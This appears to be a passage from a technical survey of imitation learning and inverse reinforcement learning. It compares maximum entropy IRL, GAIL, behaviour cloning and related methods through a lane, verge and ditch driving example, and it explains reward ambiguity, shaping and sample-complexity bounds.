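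P(ζ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ)

Here ζ is a path, f_ζ is the vector of feature counts along it, θ is the vector of reward weights, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by about 2.7. The model can therefore fit an expert who sometimes takes the second-best path.

The learner chooses the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, is a difference of feature counts:

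∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ_ζ P(ζ) f_ζ

The first term is the expert's average count and the second is the model's. If the expert collects more of a feature than the model predicts, the weight on that feature rises. The two counts are equal at the best weights, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies.

Suppose each drive on the empty three-lane road stays in one lane, and the expert's shares are again 20% left, 60% right and 20% middle. With both weights at zero, the model gives each lane a third of the drives, so the gradient is −0.13 for the left lane and 0.27 for the right. The fitted weights are 0 for the left lane and 1.10 for the right, which make the right lane three times as likely as either of the others. These weights describe the expert's preferences, whereas those in the projection method only correct the shortfalls of earlier policies.

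A real road network has too many paths to list, so the program works backwards from the ends of the paths to find each action's probability, then forwards to find how often the model visits each state. If actions have random outcomes, the 2008 method approximates by assuming that the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The states were about 300,000 road segments, and 22 features described the types of road and turn on a route. Each destination defines a slightly different decision problem, but they assumed that the drivers' weights were the same for all destinations. They learned the weights from a fifth of the usable trips and used them to predict routes for the other 7,403, given their start and end points.

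| Model | Distance shared with the driver's route (%) | Trips matched for at least 90% of the distance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4 | 43.1 |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3 | 46.6 |
| Action-by-action model, best version | 77.7 | 50.8 |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8 | 53.0 |

Maximum margin planning looks for a reward that makes the demonstrated routes clearly better than all others, which works poorly if the drivers are inconsistent. The action-by-action model assigns probabilities to the choices at each junction instead of to whole routes. If two of three equally good routes share their first stretch, it can give those two 25% each and the third 50%, while the maximum entropy model gives all three the same probability. The maximum entropy model's lead over the action-by-action model is small, though statistically significant. The experiment is better evidence that one set of weights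 can serve many destinations. It did not test recovery from mistakes, since the program had a complete road map and only predicted where people would drive.

### Occupancy measures and a learned discriminator

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why a learner should infer a reward at all if researchers will judge it by its actions. Their answer uses the occupancy measure of a policy:

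ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

The occupancy measure ρ(s, a) is the discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. Multiplying it by the reward for each state-action pair and summing gives the policy's value, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same value under every reward. Matching the expert's occupancy measure is the same as matching feature expectations with a separate feature for every state-action pair. Dividing ρ(s, a) by the total over all actions in state s recovers the policy, but in a state the expert never reaches, such as the verge, this is zero divided by zero, so the expert's occupancy measure doesn't determine what to do there.

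Ho and Ermon prove that if the learner may infer any reward at all, inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning yields a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure. The inferred rewards discourage any action the learner would otherwise take more often than the expert. A program can therefore try to match the expert's occupancy measure directly. But an exact match is a poor target in a large world, because a finite set of recordings omits most pairs of state and action, and exact matching would forbid all of them merely for lack of data.

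Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) replaces the exact match with a softer comparison. A second network, the discriminator, receives a state and an action and outputs a number D between 0 and 1. Training pushes D towards 1 for the learner's behaviour and towards 0 for the expert's. The algorithm repeats three steps.

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Adjust the discriminator to separate these from the expert's recordings.
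3. Improve the policy slightly by reinforcement learning, with −log D(s, a) as the reward.

The reward is 0.11 at D = 0.9, 0.69 at D = 0.5 and 2.3 at D = 0.1. The best possible discriminator outputs D = ρ_π / (ρ_π + ρ_E). In the lane, D is 0.5 once the learner drives there as the expert does, so the learner receives 0.69 per step. On the verge, ρ_E is zero, so D is 1 and the learner receives no reward while it stays there.

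If the learner matches the expert perfectly, D is 0.5 wherever either of them goes, and the discriminator no longer scores one action above another. This leaves no inferred reward to reuse on a different road. For this reason, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, does not fully count GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) notes that GAIL's rewards help match the expert's occupancy measure but may not correspond to any true reward.

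Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few recordings. On a simulated humanoid it matched the expert with every amount of data tested, while cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. On one task, Reacher, cloning needed fewer recordings. Cloning also had to set aside 30% of its data for validation, which put it at a disadvantage when there were few recordings. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, later found that plain cloning solves the common benchmarks well, including those from Ho and Ermon's work, if nothing restricts the model class. The results therefore support the claim that GAIL can learn from fewer demonstrations more strongly than the claim that these tasks require practice.

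### Three versions of the game

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) brought all these methods, along with behaviour cloning and DAgger, into one framework. A learner chooses a policy π, and an opponent chooses a function f that exposes a difference between the learner and the expert. The game has three versions because the imitation gap can be written as a sum in three ways. Rewards lie between −1 and 1 and are not discounted.

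The most direct way compares total rewards:

V(π_E) − V(π) = E_{π_E}[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] − E_π[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]
≤ max over f of { E_π[ Σₜ f(sₜ, aₜ) ] − E_{π_E}[ Σₜ f(sₜ, aₜ) ] }

Here f is a penalty. The inequality holds because the opponent's set of functions includes −r, the negative of the true reward. If the difference is small even for the f that makes it largest, the gap must be small too. To compute the average over π, the learner has to run π in the environment.

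The gap can also be written in terms of action values. Start with the learner in control and replace it with the expert one step at a time, beginning with the first step. This gives

V(π_E) − V(π) = Σₜ E_{s∼π_E at step t}[ Q_π(s, a_E) − Q_π(s, a_π) ]

where a_E and a_π are the expert's and the learner's actions in s, and Q_π is the total reward from taking an action and then following the learner. All the states come from the expert, so recordings are enough. But the learner does not know Q_π, so the opponent may use any candidate value function, with values between −T and T.

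Replacing the learner from the last step backwards gives the sum behind DAgger's bound:

V(π_E) − V(π) = Σₜ E_{s∼π at step t}[ Q_E(s, a_E) − Q_E(s, a_π) ]

This version uses the states the learner reaches, so it needs both practice and an expert who can say what to do in those states. The opponent chooses among candidates for Q_E, and under each candidate one wrong action reduces the return by at most the recoverability u.

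To compare the three, Swamy and colleagues average each difference over the T steps and scale the value functions down by 2T. Let ε be the largest difference the opponent can still find, as a fraction of the largest that the game allows. Undoing the scaling gives gaps of at most 2εT, 2εT² and εuT. The offline bound has an extra factor of T because value functions can be as large as T.

| | Matching rewards | Matching values offline | Matching values with a queryable expert |
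|---|---|---|---|
| States compared | The learner's with the expert's | The expert's only | The learner's only |
| Requirements | Recordings and practice | Recordings | Practice and the expert's answers |
| Order of the bound | εT | εT² | εuT |
| Examples | Abbeel and Ng's method, maximum entropy IRL, GAIL | Behaviour cloning | DAgger, AggreVaTe |

The bounds hold for every algorithm that solves the game in question, however it searches for a policy.

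### LOOP and CLIFF

Swamy and colleagues examine the bounds in two small worlds. In LOOP, the goal is to spend time in a state s₁, and the demonstrations never include another state, s₂. A learner that enters s₂ can keep making mistakes for the rest of the episode, but the expert would return at once, so u = 1. The road with a fence between the verge and the ditch behaves the same way, with the lane as s₁ and the verge as s₂. In CLIFF, u = T because a wrong action drops the learner into a state it can never leave, as if the ditch began at the edge of the lane.

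Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the learner makes a mistake at the first step with probability 0.1. If it makes that mistake in LOOP, it keeps choosing wrongly in s₂. If it avoids the mistake, it acts exactly like the expert. In both worlds it loses about 100 steps in one episode out of ten, or about 10 per episode on average. The table shows this policy's ε in each game, without constant factors.

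| Game | ε in LOOP | ε in CLIFF | Resulting bound in both worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching rewards | 0.1 | 0.1 | εT = 10 |
| Matching values offline | 0.001 | 0.001 | εT² = 10 |
| Matching values with a queryable expert | 0.1 | 0.001 | εuT = 10 |

When matching rewards, the opponent can set f to 1 for the first wrong action and for every step in the unfamiliar state, and to 0 elsewhere. The expert's total penalty is then 0, while the learner's is 100 in one episode out of ten, an average of 0.1 per step. When matching values offline, the opponent can compare actions only in the expert's states, where it finds one wrong action in 100 steps with probability 0.1, an average of 0.001 per step. With a queryable expert, the result depends on the environment. In LOOP, the expert corrects the learner at every step in s₂, whereas at the bottom of the cliff all actions are equally useless, so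 only the first mistake counts.

A learner that practises is penalised for every step it spends outside the states the expert visited, but a cloned policy is not. In reward matching, one of the two averages runs over the learner's own trajectories, so 99 steps on the verge add 99 terms to the sum. In the offline game, every term starts from a state the expert visited. The verge has probability zero there, so changing the policy on the verge doesn't change the training loss. For a finite table of states, *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) therefore has the cloned policy choose uniformly at random in every unvisited state.

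The exact offline sum does include the penalties from the excursion, inside Q_π. But the learner cannot calculate Q_π without knowing where its own actions lead. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that, without this knowledge, cloning cannot distinguish mistakes that compound over the horizon from those that do not. Practice shows the learner where its actions lead but not what the expert would do, so the learner still has to discover by trial that steering left ends the penalties.

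### What the bounds do not compare

In LOOP and CLIFF, all three bounds put the loss of the same policy at 10, because ε measures something different in each game. Reward matching ranks far ahead of cloning only if ε is held fixed. At ε = 0.001 in CLIFF, a learner matching rewards can fall in one episode out of 1,000, for an average loss of 0.1 steps. In the offline game, it can fall in one episode out of ten, for an average loss of 10. The practising learner has a better bound at the same ε, but that ε is also a stricter requirement.

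That test can be very hard to pass. Suppose the ditch begins at the edge of the lane and the learner has the same small chance of slipping at every step. To keep ε at 0.001 over 100 steps when matching rewards, it must slip no more than about once in 50,000 steps. Over 200 steps, the limit is about once in 100,000. Swamy and colleagues conclude that if mistakes are permanent, neither practice nor an expert's answers reliably prevents errors from compounding.

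The search for a policy is harder too. They describe a tree in which every action leads to a new state and the expert always takes the rightmost branch. With two actions at each state and 20 steps, there are 1,048,576 paths. A learner that matches rewards has to search among whole paths, because each choice determines which states come later. A cloning method starts from the expert's state at each level and chooses between two branches, so it considers only 40 options in all.

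The bounds also don't determine how many demonstrations a learner needs. Under the assumptions of Foster and colleagues' bound, cloning's gap also grows only linearly with the horizon for a given number of demonstrations. Swamy therefore goes too far in *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning* (2021) by suggesting that the bounds show a learner needs a simulator or a queryable expert to learn policies that perform well.

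Swamy and colleagues' experiments fit this more cautious reading. Their reward-matching method, AdRIL, gives a reward of 1 for behaviour in the expert's recordings and a small penalty for the learner's behaviour in earlier rounds. On the simulated robots they tested, cloning also matched the expert's performance once it had enough recordings, but on one of them, HalfCheetah, AdRIL learned a strong policy from far fewer.

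## What demonstrations reveal about states the expert never reached

A learner can find out where its actions lead by practising, but it needs a reward to judge whether those places are good. Gammelli and colleagues expect an inferred reward to help at places like the unfamiliar intersection in their city example. They call IRL "more generalizable" than cloning because it looks for the features that matter in the expert's routes. But many rewards can explain the same routes, and if those rewards favour different turns at the new intersection, the learner cannot tell from the recordings which one to take.

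### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

A reward of zero everywhere, which fits any recording, is only the extreme case of what Ng and Russell called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Their test of whether a reward fits a policy shows how much else is possible. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and let V(s) be the discounted total from state s onwards with the expert in control. The expert's policy is optimal if, in every state s, its action a* satisfies

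Σ P(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

for every other action a, where the sums run over the possible next states s′. The reward for the current state is the same whatever the driver does, so only the value of the next state can separate the actions, as Oh shows in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture.

On the road with the lane, verge and ditch, suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a recording shows the expert steering back from the verge. The condition then requires the lane's reward to be at least as high as the verge's and the ditch's. It does not compare the verge with the ditch, so even a learner that knew the expert's action in every state could rank those two either way.

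Recordings that cover only the lane are consistent with a higher reward in the ditch than in the lane, as long as the verge is bad enough to stop the expert from crossing it. For example, the rewards could be 1 in the lane, −100 on the verge and 12 in the ditch. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total reward is 10 for staying in the lane and 1 − 90 + 97.2 = 8.2 for crossing to the ditch, so the expert stays in the lane. But for a car already on the verge, future rewards total 108 if it steers right and only 9 if it steers left. A planner with this reward would stay in the lane if it started there, but head for the ditch if it started on the verge.

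*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves in general that even infinitely many recordings of an optimal expert leave the reward "effectively unconstrained" in states the expert does not visit. The only restriction is that rewards there must not make it worthwhile to leave the visited states.

We therefore need an extra rule to choose among the candidate rewards. Ng and Russell added a penalty on large rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that this favours rewards that are non-zero in only a few states. On the road, it would favour a positive reward in the lane and 0 elsewhere, so a car on the verge would steer back. That is the right action, but it follows from the penalty, not from any demonstration of what to do on the verge.

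#### Shaping

Another ambiguity, potential-based shaping, affects states the expert does visit. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state and change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a trajectory, each step subtracts the Φ that the previous step added, so only the Φ of the starting state remains. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the same. For example, if Φ is 20 on the verge and 0 elsewhere, driving onto the verge brings a bonus of 18. Leaving it one step later brings a penalty of 20, which discounting reduces to 18, cancelling the bonus.

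The bonus is harmless if the car receives it for arriving on the verge. But many methods learn a reward for each state and action, without the next state, so they attach the bonus to steering right in the lane. Suppose workmen dig away the verge, so that the ditch begins at the edge of the lane. When the bonus is added to the original reward of 1 per step in the lane and 0 elsewhere, steering right earns 19 before the car lands in the ditch, while staying in the lane forever is worth only 10. A car that maximizes this reward will therefore steer into the ditch, even though the reward explained the expert's behavior perfectly on the old road.

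Letting the reward depend on the next state creates a different problem. On wet grass, for example, steering left from the verge might reach the lane 90% of the time and skid into the ditch 10% of the time. A reward of 1 for the lane and 0 for the ditch then averages 0.9, but so does a reward of 0 for the lane and 9 for the ditch, so no behaviour on wet grass can distinguish them. On ice, where half the attempts end in the ditch, the averages are 0.5 and 4.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the learned reward can vary freely with the next state, it can have any average under the new transition probabilities wherever they differ from the old ones.

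### How the ditch can score above the verge

Abbeel and Ng avoid much of this freedom by allowing only rewards that are weighted sums of chosen features. How much they avoid depends on the features. For example, suppose the true reward is now 1 in the lane, 0 on the verge and −1 in the ditch, whereas the original road reward gave 0 to both the verge and the ditch.

With one feature per place, an expert who spends the whole drive in the lane has visit frequencies of (1, 0, 0). The learner's first policy spends 80% of its time on the verge, giving (0.2, 0.8, 0). The projection method's first weights are the expert's frequencies minus the learner's, (0.8, −0.8, 0). The best policy under these weights stays in the lane, which matches the expert exactly, so the algorithm stops.

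The ditch has a weight of 0 because neither the expert nor the learner has been there, and this is higher than the verge's weight of −0.8. The difference doesn't matter while the lane is open, since a car on the verge still does best by returning to the lane. But if a queue of stationary lorries blocks the lane, a learner planning with these weights would steer into the ditch to avoid the penalty for being on the verge.

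Different features give different scores to the same two places. The slope feature in the table is 0 in the lane, 0.2 on the verge and 1 in the ditch. The learner's average slope is 0.16, so the weight on slope is −0.16.

| Features | Score of the verge | Score of the ditch |
|---|---|---|
| Lane, verge, ditch | −0.8 | 0 |
| Lane, off the road | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Lane, off the road, slope | −0.832 | −0.96 |
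| Lane, on grass (the ditch is full of water) | −0.8 | 0 |

The demonstrations and the learner's first attempt are the same in every row. With a shared "off the road" feature, the learner's experience of the verge also counts against the ditch, and the slope feature ranks the ditch below the verge. Describing the verge as grass undoes this. The generalisation that Gammelli and colleagues attribute to IRL therefore comes from whoever decides which places share a feature.

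When the expert's total for a feature is zero, the feature's weight reflects only where the learner's earlier policies went. Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment contains a real case. The driver who tried to hit other cars never left the road on either side in two minutes. Yet in the reward behind the policy they selected, the penalty for being off the road to the left was nearly 20 times the penalty for being off to the right (weights of −0.1098 and −0.0056). The recording gives no reason to think that this driver minded one side more than the other.

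### Average guarantees and rare states

None of this contradicts Abbeel and Ng's theorem, because the value in their guarantee is an average over starting states. If D(s₀) is the probability of starting in s₀, the imitation gap is

V(π_E) − V(π) = Σ D(s₀) [ V(π_E; s₀) − V(π; s₀) ]

where V(π; s₀) is the value of π from that start. Suppose one 100-step drive in 10,000 begins on the verge with the lane blocked throughout. The expert would hold straight and collect 0. The learner steers into the ditch and collects −99. This adds less than 0.01 to the average gap, which a tolerance of ε = 1 would easily allow. In general, a start with probability q can hide a loss of up to ε/q. A promise about what happens given that the car is on the verge would have to bound the term in brackets for that state, however small its probability.

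The same distinction appears in the theory of the feasible set, the set of all rewards compatible with the expert's behaviour. Earlier definitions required the expert's policy to be optimal in every state. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, require only that it achieve the highest average value from the usual starting states. They point out that actions in states the expert never visits are then irrelevant, because a learner that plays the expert's actions never reaches those states. This is correct for a learner that copies the actions perfectly in the same environment, but a learner that slips, or that a gust of wind pushes onto the grass, does reach states the expert never visited.

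Their definition suits recordings because it does not depend on what the expert would do in states the expert never reached. But working out which rewards belong to the set requires knowing the results of other actions, which a deterministic expert's recordings do not contain. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli therefore look for rewards that are compatible whatever those results are. They prove that each such reward gives the expert's action at least as high an immediate reward as any alternative in the same state. It can reward the driver for holding straight, but it can't give steering right a higher immediate reward and then penalise the state it leads to. As they observe, this brings IRL closer to cloning and its limitations. The restriction does not apply to an alternative action if the learner knows its result and that result differs from the result of the expert's action.

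### Keeping the uncertainty

An algorithm that returns a single reward hides how little it knows about the ditch. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, keeps a probability for every candidate reward instead. It starts with a prior P(R), and assumes that the expert chooses better actions more often:

P(R | recordings) ∝ P(R) · Π [ exp(Q_R(s, a)/β) / Σ_b exp(Q_R(s, b)/β) ]

The product is over the recorded steps, and the sum is over all actions b. Q_R(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then acting as well as possible under R, and a larger β means a more erratic expert. A thousand drives in the lane make it likely that the verge, together with whatever lies beyond it, is worse than the lane. They give much less evidence about whether the verge or the ditch is worse, so that comparison still depends largely on the prior.

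These probabilities alone do not make the learner cautious. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, show that minimising the average loss over the candidate rewards is the same as planning with their average, so how widely the candidates vary has no effect on the plan. If the verge is certainly worth −0.1 per step and the ditch could be worth anything from −1 to 1 with an average of 0, a learner that cannot regain the lane chooses the ditch.

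Planning for the worst case may not help either. Lazzati and Metelli describe a method that minimises the largest possible shortfall from the best policy under each candidate reward. In the example, choosing the ditch risks a shortfall of 0.9 per step, if the ditch is worth −1, and choosing the verge risks 1.1, if the ditch is worth 1. A learner that had to pick one would again choose the ditch. It would stay on the verge only if it instead maximised its worst possible reward, so its choice depends on a rule that the demonstrations don't supply.

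Ramachandran and Amir suggested a prior that treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this prior can favor some policies before the expert has demonstrated anything, because more of the rewards in that range make those policies optimal. They construct priors that remove this bias, although the correction may fail once the environment changes.

With their prior, the average reward for a deterministic expert is 1 for the expert's action in a visited state, 0 for any other action there, and 1/A for every action in an unvisited state, where A is the number of actions. On the three-action road, every action on the verge or in the ditch therefore earns 1/3. A learner that knows the dynamics would return to the lane if it could, because driving as the expert did earns 1 per step there. If it could not return, it would be indifferent between the verge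 and the ditch, because the recordings show the expert in neither.

However, this reward is tied to the expert's actions rather than their results. Lazzati and Metelli tested it in a grid where the expert moved right for a few steps and stopped. They then reversed the effect of every direction in a second grid. The resulting policy behaved much like one designed to replay the recorded actions, even though those actions now moved the agent left.

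### Rewards for a different environment

Adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2018, tries to separate the reward from the effects of the dynamics. Like GAIL, it trains a discriminator to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's. It sets the probability that a step came from the expert to e^f / (e^f + π(a | s)), with

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The formula already contains the learner's action probability, so f, unlike GAIL's discriminator, can still give some actions higher values than others when the learner matches the expert. The function h can absorb the shaping terms, and the learner uses only g in the new environment. Because g depends on the state alone, it cannot store a bonus for steering right in the lane, the error that sent the car into the ditch. It also cannot represent a genuine dislike of sharp steering.

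How far a single expert determines such a reward depends on what the expert does. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume an expert who values variety, with strength λ, as well as reward. This expert takes every action with some positive probability, and better actions more often. If the reward depends only on the state, the ratio of two action probabilities gives the difference in value between the places they lead to. In the lane,

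λ log [ π(left) / π(right) ] = γ [ V(lane) − V(verge) ]

The same ratio on the verge gives the difference between the lane and the ditch. According to Rolland and colleagues' condition, these two differences are enough to find the reward on this road, up to a constant. But the second difference comes from the expert's choices on the verge, so we can't find it if the expert never goes there.

Assuming that the expert tries every action removes the difficulty, because the expert then steers onto the verge occasionally instead of never. The worse a mistake is, the less often the expert makes it, and the longer the learner must wait to see how the expert deals with it. If the right-hand side of the equation is 10λ, the expert steers onto the verge about once in 44,000 steps.

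#### Several environments

A reward that depends on actions as well as states needs more than one environment. For an expert of this kind, Rolland and colleagues start from an earlier result that a reward fits one environment exactly if

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

for some function v, and any v will do. That leaves one free number for every state. An expert with the same reward in a second environment adds another set of equations, with different transition probabilities. Rolland and colleagues prove that the two experts together determine the reward, up to a constant, if and only if a matrix built from the transition probabilities and discount factors has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

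On the road, a suitable second environment has a kerb that keeps the car in the lane and a fence that keeps it out of the ditch. Steering right then has a different result than in the first environment, both in the lane and on the verge, so the learner can distinguish a preference for steering right from a preference for where it leads, and the condition holds. But the condition assumes that the learner knows each expert's whole policy, including what the second expert would do on the verge. If every drive starts in the lane, the kerb keeps the second expert from reaching the verge, so the recordings never show what the expert would do there. The learner could then infer how the verge compares with the lane, but not how the ditch compares with either.

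In a grid of 100 cells, Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward from two experts, one whose moves were random 20% of the time and one whose moves were random 40% of the time. They also proved that no number of experts is enough to recover the reward if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. A learner can still do well in a new environment if every reward consistent with the experts' behaviour leads to optimal behaviour there. In a windy version of the grid, four experts who had faced different winds were not enough to identify the true reward, but a policy trained on the inferred reward was optimal in a wind none of them had faced.

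Knowing which features make up the reward can remove the ambiguity altogether. In a model of a firm deciding how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates, observing two experts was not enough to determine the reward across 400 states. When Rolland and colleagues restricted the reward to a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, the same two experts were enough to determine the three weights exactly.

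#### A direct test against cloning

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) compared learners that see one environment with learners that see several. They generated small worlds with 20 states and five actions, which all shared one reward but had different transition probabilities. Each learner received 100 expert trajectories, either from ten training worlds or from just one of them. The researchers then measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen worlds. The table gives this loss multiplied by 100, and lower is better. In the middle column, the training worlds all differ from one another to a similar degree, while in the last column some are much more alike than others.

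| Method | Evenly varied worlds | Unevenly varied worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, one world | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one world | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL's reward, one world | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| IRL, each world in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, choosing the most informative world | 2.86 | 12.63 |

With a single training world, the inferred reward transferred worse than the cloned policy, even though the IRL learner could replan in each new world and the cloned policy was fixed. This result is contrary to the usual argument for IRL. With several worlds, IRL did far better than cloning in the evenly varied case. In the uneven case, IRL barely beat cloning when it took each world in turn, and most of the gain came from choosing the worlds well.

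The features in this test only labelled the states and actions, so similar states shared no features. The result therefore shows how IRL transfers without useful features. It does not contradict the success of the parking and walking robots, whose designers supplied useful ones. All the worlds were also small, and the learner was given the expert's degree of randomness.

Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in an unseen world has two parts. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other is a bias that more demonstrations in the same worlds cannot reduce. It comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new world but that no training world reveals, including rewards in unreachable states.

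A well-chosen world may be one in which the expert cannot succeed. In a set of 100 mazes, the active learner often chose mazes whose goals were all walled off. In an open maze of this kind, the expert wanders at random, so the learner can infer that no reachable cell is better than another. When it chose mazes this way, without first cycling through them, the learner performed as well after 20 trajectories as it did after 100 when it took the mazes in turn.

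### Failures and rankings

A less skilled driver on the same road may provide the missing evidence. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) reports that adding worse experts can "significantly shrink" the set of compatible rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) extends the idea to cases with no optimal expert, and shows that the set shrinks steadily as imperfect demonstrations accumulate.

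The learner also needs to know roughly how bad each demonstration is. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines the feasible set for an expert whose loss lies within a known range. Suppose the lane is worth 1 per step, and a second driver spends 20 of 100 steps on the verge. If the learner knows that this driver's total is between 3 and 5 below the best possible, the verge must be worth between 0.75 and 0.85 per step. Perfect drives could not have shown this, however many there were. The ditch's value remains unknown because this driver never entered it either.

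A recorded crash includes the ditch, but a learner can easily draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose a failed drive spends 10% of its time in the lane, 10% on the verge and 80% in the ditch. Subtracting these frequencies from those of an expert who always stays in the lane gives weights of (0.9, −0.1, −0.8), which rank the three places correctly. Now suppose the recorder stops soon after the crash, so the frequencies are 50%, 45% and 5%. The weights become (0.5, −0.45, −0.05), which wrongly rank the ditch above the verge. A learner that only compares how often each place appears in good and bad drives gives the lowest weight to the place where the bad drive spent the most extra time, which need not be the place that made the drive a failure.

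Rankings avoid this if a person compares short clips. In a common model, a person who sees two clips with total rewards G₁ and G₂ prefers the second with probability

exp(βG₂) / ( exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂) )

where a larger β now means fewer mistakes. With β = 1, the person chooses the better clip 73% of the time if the totals differ by 1, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind, over clips of every length, determine the reward of every possible step. Even the shaping ambiguity disappears. If people compare only whole trajectories from the usual starting states, some shaping remains.

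A person who never makes a mistake reveals less than one who sometimes does, because perfect answers give the order of the clips but not the size of the differences between them. The order might show that the lane is better than the verge and the verge better than the ditch, but not whether regaining the lane justifies a 10% risk of skidding into the ditch, which a driver on wet grass has to decide. Noisy answers are more informative only if people make mistakes in the way the formula assumes and there are enough answers to measure how often they do.

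Comparisons can cover states that an expert would never visit, because a person can judge a clip of a car in a ditch without driving into a ditch. But someone has to produce the clip first, in a simulator or with an expendable car.

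## What practice gains and what it costs

A learner that practices reaches states no expert would visit and learns where its actions lead. Theorists have worked out how many demonstrations this knowledge can replace and how much practice it takes to acquire.

### What a map is worth

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared three learners in a world with |S| states, T steps and a reward of up to 1 per step. The first has N recordings of the expert. The second has no recordings, but acts for N episodes and can ask the expert for the right action in every state it reaches. The third has N recordings and also knows the probability of every transition. None of them can generalise, so the expert's action in one state at one step gives no information about other states or steps.

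With recordings alone, every method loses at least the order of |S|T²/N in the worst case. The proof uses a world that works like a drive through a series of junctions. At each junction, the expert's turn leads to another, randomly chosen junction. Any other turn leads to a dead end, where the car stays without reward for the rest of the drive. One junction is very common, and each of the others comes up at a given step with probability 1/(N+1), so there is about a 37% chance that none of the N recordings includes it at that step. At a junction that no recording includes, the learner knows neither the expert's turn nor where any turn leads, so it has to guess.

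Suppose there are 100 rare junctions with two turns each, and 10,000 recordings. At each step the car has about a 1% chance of meeting a rare junction, a 0.37% chance of meeting one that the recordings missed, and a 0.18% chance of taking the wrong turn at one. Over 100 steps it loses 8.7 steps of reward on average. Over 200 steps it loses 32.8, nearly four times as much, because a longer drive has more junctions and each wrong turn loses more reward.

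Asking the expert does not help in this world. Once the learner leaves the expert's route, it is in the dead end, where the answers are useless. It learns most by following the expert throughout, which produces an ordinary demonstration. Plain cloning already achieves the order of |S|T²/N with a deterministic expert, so neither queries nor better use of the recordings can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case. This is consistent with the advantages of querying that Sriraman and colleagues found with noisy experts and Viano and colleagues found with simple value functions, since both depend on extra assumptions. It is also consistent with Foster and colleagues' better bound, which applies to learners that use the same parameters at every step.

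A driver with a map could see which turn leads to the dead end. Since no recording of the expert ends there, the driver would take the other turn. MIMIC-MD, Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm for known transitions, generalizes this reasoning to cases where the expert is deterministic.

1. Shuffle the recordings and split them into two halves, D₁ and D₂.
2. Consider only policies that copy the expert's action in every state that D₁ contains at the same time step.
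3. In D₂, find the trajectories that at some point enter a state missing from D₁. From that point on, count how often the expert is in each state and takes each action.
4. Among the policies from line 2, choose the one whose own frequencies, which the program computes from the known transitions, are closest to these counts.

The learner and the expert act identically while they stay in states that D₁ covers, so the learner can lose reward only on trajectories that leave those states. The chance that a trajectory has left them is at most of order |S|T/N. Estimating how such a rare event divides among |S| states, using about N recordings, produces a total error of about

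√( |S| · (|S|T/N) · (1/N) ) = |S|√T/N

at each step. Over T steps the loss is of order |S|T^{3/2}/N, which improves on cloning by a factor of √T.

Abbeel and Ng's method and GAIL match the expert's frequencies in every state, even where the recordings already show what to do. The usual analysis of such matching gives a loss of order T√(|S|/N). The table compares the three orders of growth for 100 states and 100 steps, ignoring constants.

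| Recordings | Cloning | Matching everywhere | MIMIC-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

Matching everywhere has a better guarantee than cloning when demonstrations are scarce, but a worse one when they are plentiful. Rajaraman and colleagues conjecture that a method must copy the known actions exactly, as MIMIC-MD does, to combine both advantages.

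Even when the learner knows the transitions, its loss can be of order |S|T/N. In another of their worlds, the car stays in its starting state for the whole episode, and only the expert's action earns a reward. If the recordings don't include that state, the learner doesn't know which action the expert would take, and knowing the transitions doesn't help because every action leads to the same state.

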